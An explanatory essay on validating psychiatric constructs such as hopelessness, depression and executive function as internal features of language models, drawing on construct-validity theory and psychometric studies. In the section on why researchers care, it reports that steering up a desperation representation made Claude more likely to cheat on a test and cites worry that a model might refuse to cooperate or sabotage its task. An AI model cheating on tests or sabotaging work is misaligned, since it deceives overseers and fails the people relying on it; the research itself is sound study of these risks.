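# Whether psychiatric constructs can be validated as internal features of AI models

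## What psychiatric constructs and internal features are

Psychiatric constructs are properties such as depression, hopelessness or executive function (the control processes a person uses to hold back a habitual response, update working memory and switch between tasks). Clinicians and researchers can't observe these properties directly, so they use theory to infer them from what people say and do. Since 2024, some researchers have looked for counterparts of these constructs inside large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can record all of a network's internal activity and alter any part of it, which they can't do with a brain, but they still have to infer what the recorded numbers represent.

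### What a clinician infers

Suppose a man tells a clinician that when his bus came late on Monday, his first thought was that he always gets these things wrong. Later he mentions a promotion he did not apply for, and he attributes a good appraisal to a kind manager. A clinician trained in the tradition of Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist whose cognitive model underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, may suspect that all three remarks come from a belief that he is incapable. Beck called this kind of global belief about the self a core belief. It lies at the centre of a schema, an organised structure of beliefs that shapes what a person notices, remembers, thinks and does. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a core belief as the common source of a person's passing thoughts, ways of coping, attention, memory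 and explanations of events. The clinician has only inferred the belief from three remarks, each of which has an innocent explanation. A colleague might infer a passing low mood or ordinary modesty instead.

According to *Measuring the menu, not the food*, mainstream psychology distrusted inferences of this sort until the mid-1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) did much to make them respectable. It defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To ascribe a construct is to say that people who have the attribute will, with some probability, act in manner Y in situation X. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly on evidence as slight as the patient leaning over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. They argued that the psychiatrist's rating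 is one more fallible sample of behaviour, and that nothing guarantees it is better than a test score. So there may be no final standard against which to check the inference. The next section explains how psychologists defend such inferences anyway.

### Contents, processes and disorders

Some constructs are mental contents, such as beliefs, expectations and moods, which people can usually put into words. Hopelessness, the example used below, is one. According to *Psychometric properties and measurement invariance of the Beck hopelessness scale (BHS)*, Beck's theory treats it as a generalised negative expectation of the future, in which a person overestimates the chance of bad events and underestimates the chance of good ones. Its usual operationalisation (the procedure that stands in for the construct in a study) is the Beck Hopelessness Scale, a questionnaire of 20 true-or-false statements.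 *When digital engagement meets climate concern*, a study of adolescents that used the scale, quotes one of them: "My future seems dark to me."

Inhibition and attention are processes that act on whatever material a mind is handling, and a person can be good or bad at them without being able to describe them usefully. This makes them much harder to look for in a language model than a symptom such as hopelessness. A model's training text is full of sentences that express hopelessness, but a sentence about inhibition only describes the process. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, restricted their search to symptoms that language can represent, such as guilt and low self-esteem. They left out processes such as impaired attention, which they thought might need new analytic tools.

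Disorders such as depression are different again, because each diagnosis groups symptoms together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychiatry* (2010) says that the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, treats disorders as syndromes, meaning sets of symptoms that occur together and run a typical course, in most cases with no agreement about the cause. Two people with the same diagnosis may have no symptom in common. Patients with depression can differ almost as much. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,030 different symptom profiles among 3,703 patients in one large treatment study, all of whom met the criteria for depression.

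It is therefore unclear what one should expect to find inside a system that "has" depression. If the symptoms share a cause, there might be one thing to look for. But according to the network theory of mental disorder, which Lee and colleagues adopt, there need not be, because the symptoms cause each other. Guilt brings on low mood, low mood brings on hopelessness, and hopelessness deepens the guilt, until the person cannot get out of the loop. Someone who accepts this theory should look for relations among several internal features, and a single "depression feature" would be weak evidence on its own.

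### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second module, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both modules add their results to the list that was already there. The running list at each token position is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is its state after layer $\ell$, then, with a rescaling step left out,

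$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention module has made its addition. This is the form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use. After the last layer the model turns the final position's list into a probability for every possible next token. To write text, it selects a token, appends it and repeats the procedure.

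Activations are all the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. Google's Gemma-3-27B-PT, the model that Zhu and colleagues studied, has 62 layers and a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide, so a 100-token paragraph produces more than 33 million activations in the residual stream alone.

To interpret these lists, researchers treat each one as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a line in that space along which the model's activity varies with some property. In two dimensions, for example, let the direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. A sentence whose activations are $h = (2, 1)$ scores $v^\top h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$, and a sentence at $(1, -1)$ scores $-0.2$. If gloomy sentences reliably score high and cheerful ones low, $v$ is a candidate for a gloom direction. Researchers look for directions because single units are often uninterpretable,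 since one unit may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The model's computation also gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special status.

An internal feature is a property of the activations, usually a direction, that somebody claims represents something identifiable. Barez and colleagues require that it predict the presence of the concept and that changing it change the model's behaviour accordingly. They also warn that directions are only an approximation, since some concepts have curved or scattered representations, and that a direction that meets both requirements may be one of several structures involved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes features as "hypotheses about variables used by the model", which is very close to what Cronbach and Meehl said about constructs. Anyone who claims to have found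 a "hopelessness feature" is therefore inferring both what hopelessness is and what the activations represent.

It also matters which kind of model the numbers come from. A base model has learned only to predict text. If it is given the words "When I think about the next ten years", it will continue as any plausible writer of them might, cheerful or despairing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the view that such a model is best understood as a simulator of many characters. An instruct model is the same network after further training to follow instructions as an assistant. Beckmann and Butlin favour an account in which the other characters remain available after this training, but the model produces the helpful assistant by default.

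Researchers choose between base and instruct models according to their purpose. Zhu and colleagues used a base model to study how it represents patients' symptoms, since safety training might have distorted that representation. Wu and colleagues used instruct models because they wanted to change how a model responds in the first person. A result from one kind of model may not hold for the other.

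### Encoding hopelessness, using it and being hopeless

The line "My future seems dark to me" could also appear in a patient's diary that somebody has pasted into a chatbot. Reports on this subject often treat three claims about what happens next as one.

The most modest claim is that the model encodes hopelessness, meaning that its activations carry information about the hopelessness in the text. This is to be expected, because the mood of a passage helps to predict its next word. But the information is about the diarist rather than the model. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, reports that in a study by Anthropic, the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented the emotions of different characters in a story separately. The model also may not use the information in its activations. Barez and colleagues stress that being able to decode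 a concept does not, in general, show that the model's computation relies on it.

A stronger claim is that the model uses this encoding in its own answers. Suppose the user then asks whether a struggling bakery will survive the year. If strengthening the hopelessness direction makes the model more likely to answer no, and weakening it has the opposite effect, the encoding shapes the answer. Gloomy output alone would not establish that the model uses the encoding. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on depressive choices, such as staying in bed, later produced language of fatigue, failure and hopelessness in unrelated contexts, but this broad change in behaviour does not show which activations were responsible. A model can also use the encoding while pretending, since writing convincing lines for a despairing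 character in a play presumably draws on whatever the model encodes about despair.

The strongest claim is that the model is itself in the state, hopeless in something like the way the diarist is. People mean at least two things by this, one of which is that the model feels hopeless. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, separates the question of whether a model feels anything from questions about what a state does and how it relates to other states, and points out that a representation can influence behaviour without producing any experience. Lee and colleagues say their findings are not evidence that models suffer or have mental disorders in a clinical sense.

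In the other, functional sense, a model has hopelessness if something in it plays the part that hopelessness plays in a person. Wu and colleagues use "belief" this way. They count a model as having a belief if its responses fit together as Beck's theory predicts, and they leave aside whether the model experiences anything. For hopelessness, the pattern would presumably include expecting failure on matters unrelated to the diary, giving up early and discounting good news, and it would have to last after the conversation changed topic. A model could use its hopelessness direction to answer the question about the bakery without doing any of this.

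In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) apply a strict test for emotion. The state must reorganise processing, as fear does when it narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They do not require a body or conscious feeling, and they allow that a group of people can be collectively afraid. In their view, Claude's emotion representations change what the model writes but not how it processes information, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

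That last step seems too quick. The structure is fixed, but the model recomputes its attention weights from the residual stream, so a direction added to the stream could well change which parts of the text later layers draw on. Researchers can measure whether it does so in the way that fear or hopelessness would. Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger argument when they ask for changes that are sustained and spread across several systems, because a shift in the next few words does not meet that requirement.

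It is also unclear who or what would be hopeless. Beckmann and Butlin list candidates including the model as a whole, its run through a single conversation, and the character it is playing. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom they discuss, thinks too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything lasting to exist. They reply that attention carries forward much internal information that never appears in the transcript. The dispute is unresolved, and it matters particularly for psychiatric constructs because most of them are supposed to belong to someone and last for a while.

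### Why researchers want to know

The most practical reason to look for psychiatric constructs inside a model is to read symptoms from patients' own language. Standard depression questionnaires add symptoms up into one score, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this discards differences that patients' descriptions preserve. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is not a safe substitute. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4's account of depression underweighted suicidality and overweighted slowed or agitated movement, compared with ratings by experts and patients. Reading the model's activations directly might work better. This only requires that the model encode the symptoms, whether or not it is ever gloomy itself.

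Others want to test theories of mental disorder. Beck's model implies that when someone acquires a core belief, their attention, coping and explanations should all shift to match. It would be unethical to instil a belief of worthlessness in a volunteer to test this, but Wu and colleagues could train one into a language model. Lee and colleagues hope for computer models of psychopathology that can talk, for use in research and in training clinicians. To test these theories, it is not enough to show that a model encodes a construct, because the theories are about what a belief or symptom does. Even a model that behaves as Beck predicted may be reproducing how people behave or how they describe themselves, since it learned from human writing that presumably includes a good deal about Beck. The Luo Lab summary calls it debatable whether the way a language model handles emotion can teach us about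 how the brain handles it.

A third group is interested in the models themselves. Lee and colleagues worry that an autonomous agent with a computational analogue of paranoia might refuse to cooperate or sabotage its task. In the Anthropic study, strengthening the representation of desperation made Claude more likely to cheat on a test, which led Luo Lab to suggest "a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention" for models. An operator who wants such a monitor can set aside whether the model feels anything. It matters far more which activations cause the behaviour and whether they appear early enough for someone to intervene.

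## How a psychological construct is validated in people

A psychologist who claims that a questionnaire measures hopelessness cannot check its scores against hopelessness itself. One way round this is to see how well the test predicts a criterion, an outcome that people already care about. An employer may be content with a test that predicts a worker's output, whatever the test measures. But for most constructs the criterion is itself fallible, as a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity is. Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by whether its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts.

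Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That is enough to use X for predicting sweating. Saying that X measures proneness to anxiety is a larger claim, and a sceptic could reply that it measures academic ambition. So they added more imaginary results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. Patients with anxiety states score highest on average, followed by patients with depression and then people with no diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes it hard to argue that it measures ambition. Each result is weak evidence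 alone, but it would be difficult to find another construct that fits them all.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the interlocking laws that make up a theory. These laws connect observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to each other, and they may be statistical. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and it is scientifically admissible only if some of the laws around it involve things people can observe. On this account, nobody yet knows exactly what anxiety is, because nobody knows all the laws that involve it.

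Two very different procedures can measure the same construct if a theory connects both to it. No single instrument measures the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room, but physicists have a well-supported theory that covers both. A questionnaire and a direction in a language model's activations could in principle measure one construct too, but nobody has a comparable theory that covers both patients and language models.

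A new measure can also become more trusted than the one that first gave it credibility. People originally trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They now trust it over touch because observers agreed better about the mercury than about how things felt, and because melting points and gas pressures followed more regular laws when people measured temperature with it. An activation measure that starts by imitating clinicians' ratings might improve on them in the same way, if it also made other relations more regular.

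Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on laboratory puzzles that require creativity, about 36 per cent is a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity, and 84 per cent is the upper limit. Few psychologists make such estimates. As a result, according to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

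### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same construct, or because some people tick extreme answers on every questionnaire. Similarly, in one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave that teacher high ratings on everything. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) concludes that every test score mixes the trait with the method, and that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits by several methods.

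Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is their separation from measures of other constructs. The matrix below illustrates both for depression and anxiety, using invented numbers.

| | Depression, questionnaire | Anxiety, questionnaire | Depression, clinician | Anxiety, clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Depression, questionnaire** | (0.90) | | | |
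| **Anxiety, questionnaire** | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| **Depression, clinician** | **0.55** | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
| **Anxiety, clinician** | 0.28 | **0.50** | 0.45 | (0.75) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, meaning how consistent each measure's results are, for instance when the same people take it twice. They should be the highest in the table. The bold figures, 0.55 and 0.50, are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. They have to be high for the measures to have convergent validity. The figures 0.30 and 0.28 are correlations between different traits measured by different methods. They should be the lowest, but need not be zero, since depressed people are often anxious too.

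The invented measures do well so far. Campbell and Fiske also require two measures of the same trait to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits made by the same method. The clinicians' ratings pass because their depression and anxiety scores correlate 0.45, which is below both bold figures. The questionnaires fail because their depression and anxiety scores correlate 0.60. When one trait is measured by questionnaire and the other by clinicians, the correlation drops to about 0.29, so much of the 0.60 probably comes from the questionnaire format. The last requirement is that the traits show the same pattern of relations whatever the method, and it takes at least three traits to test.

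Someone who saw only the 0.55 would think the depression questionnaire had passed. Campbell and Fiske complained that most published studies reported only fragments like this, and most of the complete matrices they could find were bad. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

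### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes correlations look smaller than they are. If each score is a stable part plus random error, the reliability $r_{xx}$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that comes from the stable part. Errors that are unrelated to everything else add variance to both measures without adding any agreement, so they shrink the correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$. Dividing by that factor estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

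$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

For the two depression measures in the matrix this gives $0.55/\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.80} = 0.55/0.849 \approx 0.65$.

The correction does not remove method effects. A person who ticks extreme answers this week will probably do so next week, so the habit counts as part of the stable score. The correlation between the two questionnaires rises from 0.60 to 0.69, but they still fail.

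Sometimes the correction shows that two measures are indistinguishable. Campbell and Fiske reprint a study of animal drives that measured both hunger and thirst by running in an activity wheel. The two measures correlated 0.87 and had reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.92, so the corrected correlation is almost exactly 1. Wheel running evidently did not distinguish hunger from thirst, although it measured each reliably. Hunger measured by the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box. Researchers still use the matrix, and Marsh et al. have extended it with latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates with the error already removed.

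### When names mislead

The jingle fallacy is the assumption that two measures with the same name measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a study of 57 people's attitudes towards authority. An interview and a checklist of descriptive traits each produced a score for attitude towards one's boss, and the two scores correlated −0.10. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem between researchers. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

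The jangle fallacy is the assumption that two constructs are different because they have different names. In the 1930s, for example, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test was meant to measure something distinct from ordinary mental ability. Its subtest on recognising mental states correlated 0.23 and 0.31 with two other social subtests, but 0.47 with a vocabulary test. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data gave no support to social intelligence as a separate dimension.

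Both errors are easy to make with a language model. A researcher who finds a direction that responds to hopeless sentences will naturally call it a hopelessness direction, but the label comes from the sentences the researcher chose. The direction might respond equally to grief or to any unpleasant statement about the future.

### What a failed prediction counts against

If a test of anxiety does not predict sweating, the test may be bad, the theory that anxious people sweat may be wrong, or the experimenter may have failed to frighten anyone. Cronbach and Meehl accept that researchers cannot tell which from the result alone. They have to consider how much independent evidence supports the test, the theory and the experiment. For example, when a child has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, psychologists now doubt the teachers, although the first intelligence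 tests were considered credible because their results agreed with teachers' judgments.

The construct itself may have to change. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an investigator who tries seven tests of intelligence and finds that only four, among them vocabulary and general information, correlate with one another. The investigator decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle explained entirely in mime correlates strongly with those four tests, and the investigator has to revise the definition again.

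This flexibility can protect a favourite test from any result. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory or the test to collect new data, normally before publishing the new version. They also say that repeated failures eventually discredit a claim, because a construct that survives every failure is too loosely defined to predict anything.

A failed prediction is easier to explain away with language models than with people. Suppose that strengthening a hopelessness direction does not make what a model writes about the struggling bakery more pessimistic. The direction may represent something other than hopelessness, or the researcher may have strengthened it too little. It is also possible that the direction does represent hopelessness but Beck's theory, which was about people, does not apply to the model. Unless researchers say in advance which result would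 count against which claim, they can hold on to every claim after a failed prediction.

### Validating a diagnosis

Someone who diagnoses a patient also claims that patients with that diagnosis belong together. Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed testing this claim in five phases: describe the clinical picture, carry out laboratory studies, exclude other disorders, follow the patients up and study their families. When they applied the method to schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. They concluded that the good-prognosis cases were a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

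Kendell and Jablensky (2003) objected in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* that the method assumes disorders are separate entities. A high rate of a disorder among patients' relatives is as consistent with a continuous trait, like height, as with a distinct illness. When Robins and Guze could not predict every patient's outcome, they thought their criteria needed refining and did not consider that the disorder might have no boundary.

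Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis defined by its symptoms valid only if a "zone of rarity" surrounds it, meaning that few people have symptoms that fall between it and neighbouring diagnoses, or between it and normality. Most attempts to find such zones had failed when Kendell and Jablensky wrote, although they thought most of the necessary research had not yet been done. A diagnosis without clear edges can still be useful, because it can help a clinician predict the outcome and choose a treatment. They report that the genetic basis of generalised anxiety disorder seems very similar, and perhaps identical, to that of major depression. The two traits in the invented matrix may therefore be less distinct than a reader would assume from their names.

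In a language model, a classifier trained on texts labeled "depressed" and "not depressed" cannot show whether a zone of rarity lies between the two, because it will divide texts into two groups simply because the researcher supplied two labels. The researcher would have to leave the labels out and check whether intermediate cases are scarce.

### Whether the attribute has to exist

Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis valid only if it has a real boundary. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, similarly argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They think validity theory has paid too much attention to correlation and too little to what exists and what causes what. Two things can correlate without one causing the other. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their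 vocabularies because both grow with age, so shoe size will also correlate with much else that vocabulary predicts. Shoe size still does not measure vocabulary, because differences in vocabulary do not cause differences in shoe size.

The rival tradition validates the interpretation of test scores. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, set out this view in a 1989 chapter and restated it in 1995. The 1995 paper, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take on them. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A test can also miss part of the construct, or its scores can reflect something irrelevant, as when a history test is so hard to read that it penalises poor readers who know their history.

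American testing bodies have largely adopted this view. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME's *Testing Standards* describes as the "gold standard" of guidance on testing, date from 2014, and a committee is revising them. They define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting scores for a proposed use, as NISS (2015), the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, quotes them. They list five sources of evidence:

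- the content of the test, such as whether a depression questionnaire covers sleep and guilt as well as sadness;
- response processes, meaning how people arrive at their answers;
- internal structure, or whether the items relate to each other as the theory predicts;
- relations to other variables, which include everything in the multitrait-multimethod matrix;
- the consequences of testing, such as what happens to a suicidal patient whom the questionnaire misses.

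Interpretability research most resembles the study of response processes. Padilla and Benítez (2014) say in *Validity evidence based on response processes* that interest in these processes is as old as the idea of validity. Messick thought that studying them directly might give the most illuminating evidence, though in 1995 the simplest way to do this was to ask people to think aloud.

Both accounts of validity have weaknesses. Reading ability exists, and it affects scores on Messick's badly written history test, so the test is a valid measure of reading by the definition that Borsboom and colleagues give. A realist can answer that how purely a test measures something is a separate question, but purity is important to a teacher choosing a test. Depression is also a hard case for this definition. If its symptoms cause each other, as the network theory that Borsboom later developed holds, there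 may be no single attribute behind the answers to a depression questionnaire, and the total score would not be a valid measure of one. Messick could still accept the total as a summary of how a patient is doing, provided that evidence supported this use. But his broad standard lets researchers collect favourable correlations without asking what produces the scores.

To apply the realist view to a feature in a language model, a researcher must first say whose hopelessness the feature measures. If it measures the diarist's, the attribute exists, and the researcher must show that differences in writers' hopelessness cause differences in the feature's activity. Rewriting diary entries so that only the hopelessness changes would test part of this. If it measures the model's own hopelessness, the researcher must show that the model has such a state, and agreement with diaries can't show that, however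 close it is. A researcher could instead propose that the feature is the attribute and treat the model's answers as the measurements. Strengthening the feature and checking whether the answers change would then test the causal claim directly, which psychologists can rarely do with people. Whether "hopelessness" is the right name for the feature would still depend on the rest of the nomological network.

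On Messick's view, the researcher has to state how the scores will be interpreted and used. Suppose a clinic wants to use a model's hopelessness feature to rank diary entries so that staff read the most hopeless first. The feature's scores would have to agree with clinicians' ratings and be distinguishable from scores for sadness, and someone would have to find out what happens to patients whose entries rank low. An operator who wants a warning that an AI agent is about to give up would need evidence about the agent's behaviour, so a feature that is valid for the clinic could be useless to the operator.

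The realist demand for causes seems the better standard for AI models, since researchers can intervene on a network and have little excuse for stopping at correlations. But Messick's insistence on a stated use prevents a common mistake, which is to treat differences between texts as differences between models. Psychologists usually compute correlations across people, whereas researchers studying a single model usually compute them across texts. If a feature correctly ranks a thousand diaries by hopelessness, that shows it can distinguish between diaries. To claim that one model is more hopeless than another, a researcher would have to compare models.

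## The evidence for executive function, schemas and depression in people

When a researcher matches a model's internal feature to a psychiatric construct, anything unclear about the construct makes the match unclear too. Psychologists still disagree about the structure of executive function, schemas and depression, the three constructs that researchers most often look for in language models. The disagreement is easiest to follow for executive function, because psychologists have measured it with timed tasks in thousands of people.

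### Two classic tests of executive function

In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of words. Saying "red" is harder when the red letters spell BLUE, because reading is automatic and people have to suppress it. In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions and Their Contributions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) tested students on 60 mismatched words and 72 strings of coloured asterisks. Each student's score was the difference in average response time between the two. The students were 166 milliseconds slower on the mismatched words.

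In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by the colour, number or shape of the symbols on them. They are told whether they sorted each card correctly, but not which rule applies. In the version that Miyake and colleagues used, the rule changed after eight correct cards in a row. The main score is the number of perseverative errors, which people make when they keep sorting by the old rule.

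Clinicians trusted such tests largely because some patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on them. Miyake and colleagues call this a rather loose criterion. Some patients with frontal damage pass, and some with damage elsewhere fail badly. Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, adds that "frontal lobe damage" covers injuries that vary greatly in location and extent, so it is a poor standard for validating tests. Different researchers had also described the card-sorting test as a measure of set shifting, inhibition, flexibility, problem solving or categorisation, apparently without testing these descriptions independently.

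Part of the problem is task impurity. An executive function always works on some other process, such as reading or remembering, so any test of executive function also tests that process. For example, a person who has trouble holding words in mind may make perseverative errors on a sorting test because they forget the current rule. A low score on one executive test is therefore weak evidence of poor executive function.

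### Inhibition, updating and shifting

Miyake and colleagues tried to get round task impurity by using several tasks for each function. They gave 137 undergraduates at the University of Colorado nine fairly simple tasks over two sessions:

- For inhibition, the students did the Stroop task, looked away from a sudden flash to catch a target on the other side, and withheld a practised response when they heard a tone.
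- For updating, they kept track of the latest word in each of several categories, recalled the last four letters of a list of unpredictable length, and counted tones of three pitches at once.
- For shifting, they alternated between adding 3 and subtracting 3, between judging numbers and judging letters, and between the outline of a figure and the small shapes that composed it.

They analysed the scores with confirmatory factor analysis. In this method the researcher says in advance which tasks share an underlying variable, or factor, and then checks how well that arrangement reproduces the correlations between tasks. With all variables standardised, a score on task $i$ is

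$$x_i = \lambda_i F + u_i,$$

where $F$ is the factor, $\lambda_i$ (the loading) is how strongly the task depends on it, and $u_i$ is everything else, including colour naming, strategy and random error. If the leftover parts are unrelated, two tasks with the same factor correlate $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Two tasks whose factors correlate $\phi$ with each other correlate $\lambda_1\lambda_2\phi$. With loadings of 0.5 and a $\phi$ of 0.6, those figures are 0.25 and 0.15. Tasks can therefore be almost unrelated while the functions behind them are closely related.

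The data roughly matched this pattern. No two of the nine tasks correlated above 0.34, but the estimated correlations between the factors ranged from 0.42 for shifting and inhibition to 0.63 for updating and inhibition. A model with three correlated factors fitted better than a one-factor model, and much better than a model with three uncorrelated factors. Miyake and colleagues concluded that executive functions show both unity and diversity, and later researchers have mostly used those terms in their debates.

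The evidence for diversity was weaker than its later fame suggests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between updating and inhibition ran from 0.30 to 0.96. Treating the two as a single factor worsened the fit statistic by 4.00, just above the 3.84 needed for significance, so a slightly different group of students might well have produced two factors.

The same study tested what the card-sorting test measures. Shifting predicted perseverative errors with a coefficient of 0.38, and adding inhibition did not improve the prediction. This supports the usual description of the test as a measure of shifting. But shifting accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variance (0.38 squared), so most of the differences between people's scores came from something else.

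### Whether the factors replicate

In the review *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues (2018) gathered factor analyses of 46 samples totaling 9,756 people. They could reanalyze 21 of the samples using the correlations between tasks. They simulated 5,000 new samples from each set of correlations, fitted seven competing models to each new sample, and counted how often each model both reached a solution and met conventional standards of fit.

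No model passed consistently. Among adults, the three-factor model passed in 25 to 32 per cent of simulations by the lenient standards, depending on the index of fit. A nested model did best, at 41 to 42 per cent. In it, one common factor influences every task, and updating and shifting each have an extra factor. Inhibition has none because the common factor accounts for what the inhibition tasks share. Even the model that each adult study had originally published passed only 37 to 44 per cent of the time. Karr and colleagues suspect that journals favoured well-fitting models from samples too small to support them.

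These percentages show that one good fit in 150 students is weak evidence for the three-factor model, but they don't show that the model is false. A simulation based on a small sample reproduces its noise, and complicated models often fail to reach a solution on noisy data. Karr and colleagues also found a jingle problem within a single task, since the 16 adult studies that used a Stroop task derived six different scores from it.

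Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A cognitive neurogenetic approach to uncovering the structure of executive functions*, reduced some of the noise by using a much larger sample. They tested 2,110 Chinese adults on nine tasks and compared 12 models. The single-factor model fitted very badly, which is good evidence that executive functions are at least partly distinct. But five models fitted well, including both the three-factor model and the nested one. Updating and inhibition correlated 0.71, while shifting correlated only 0.23 and 0.27 with them. To choose among the five models, the researchers used brain scans from 870 participants. Resting connectivity patterns predicted people's scores on the common factor and the shifting-specific factor, but not on the updating-specific factor, so they preferred a model with just a common factor and a shifting factor.

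Later studies still disagree about the factor structure of executive function. Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026), in *Miyake Revisited*, gave an open-source set of nine tasks to 247 young adults and found that three correlated factors fitted best, although some of the fit indices were equivocal. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function* reports two factors at about age ten, three through middle adolescence and two again from about fifteen. *Executive Functions and Impulsivity as Transdiagnostic Correlates of Psychopathology in Childhood*, however, describes the nested model as well replicated. Most of these results suggest that the tasks measure something in common and that shifting is at least partly separate. The evidence for a separate factor is weakest for inhibition, which makes results from the Stroop task, the most popular measure of inhibition, harder to interpret.

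### Robust effects and unreliable scores

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on cognitive tasks twice, three weeks apart, to see whether the tasks ranked them in the same order both times. Reliabilities for the Stroop score were 0.60 and 0.66 in two samples. For the stop-signal task, in which a tone tells people to withhold a response, they were 0.36 and 0.49. An impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.89, so the students were not unusually changeable.

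Subtraction causes much of the problem. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. Response times in one sample had reliabilities of 0.74 when all the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. If two scores have equal variances and independent errors, an average reliability of $\bar r$ and a correlation of $r_{12}$, the reliability of their difference is

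$$r_D = \frac{\bar r - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}.$$

If scores in the two conditions have an average reliability of $\bar r = 0.80$ and a correlation of $r_{12} = 0.70$, the reliability of the difference between them is $0.10/0.30 \approx 0.33$. People who are quick in one condition are usually quick in the other, so the subtraction removes most of the stable differences between people but keeps the measurement error from both conditions.

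Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox because the Stroop effect is one of the most dependable in psychology. A project that repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories reproduced it every time. But an effect is easiest to reproduce when everyone shows it to about the same degree, which leaves little difference between people for a test to measure. Unreliable scores also make it hard to detect an ability that two tasks share. In the students' data, the Stroop and flanker slowdowns correlated at 0.14, and correcting for unreliability raised this only to 0.25.

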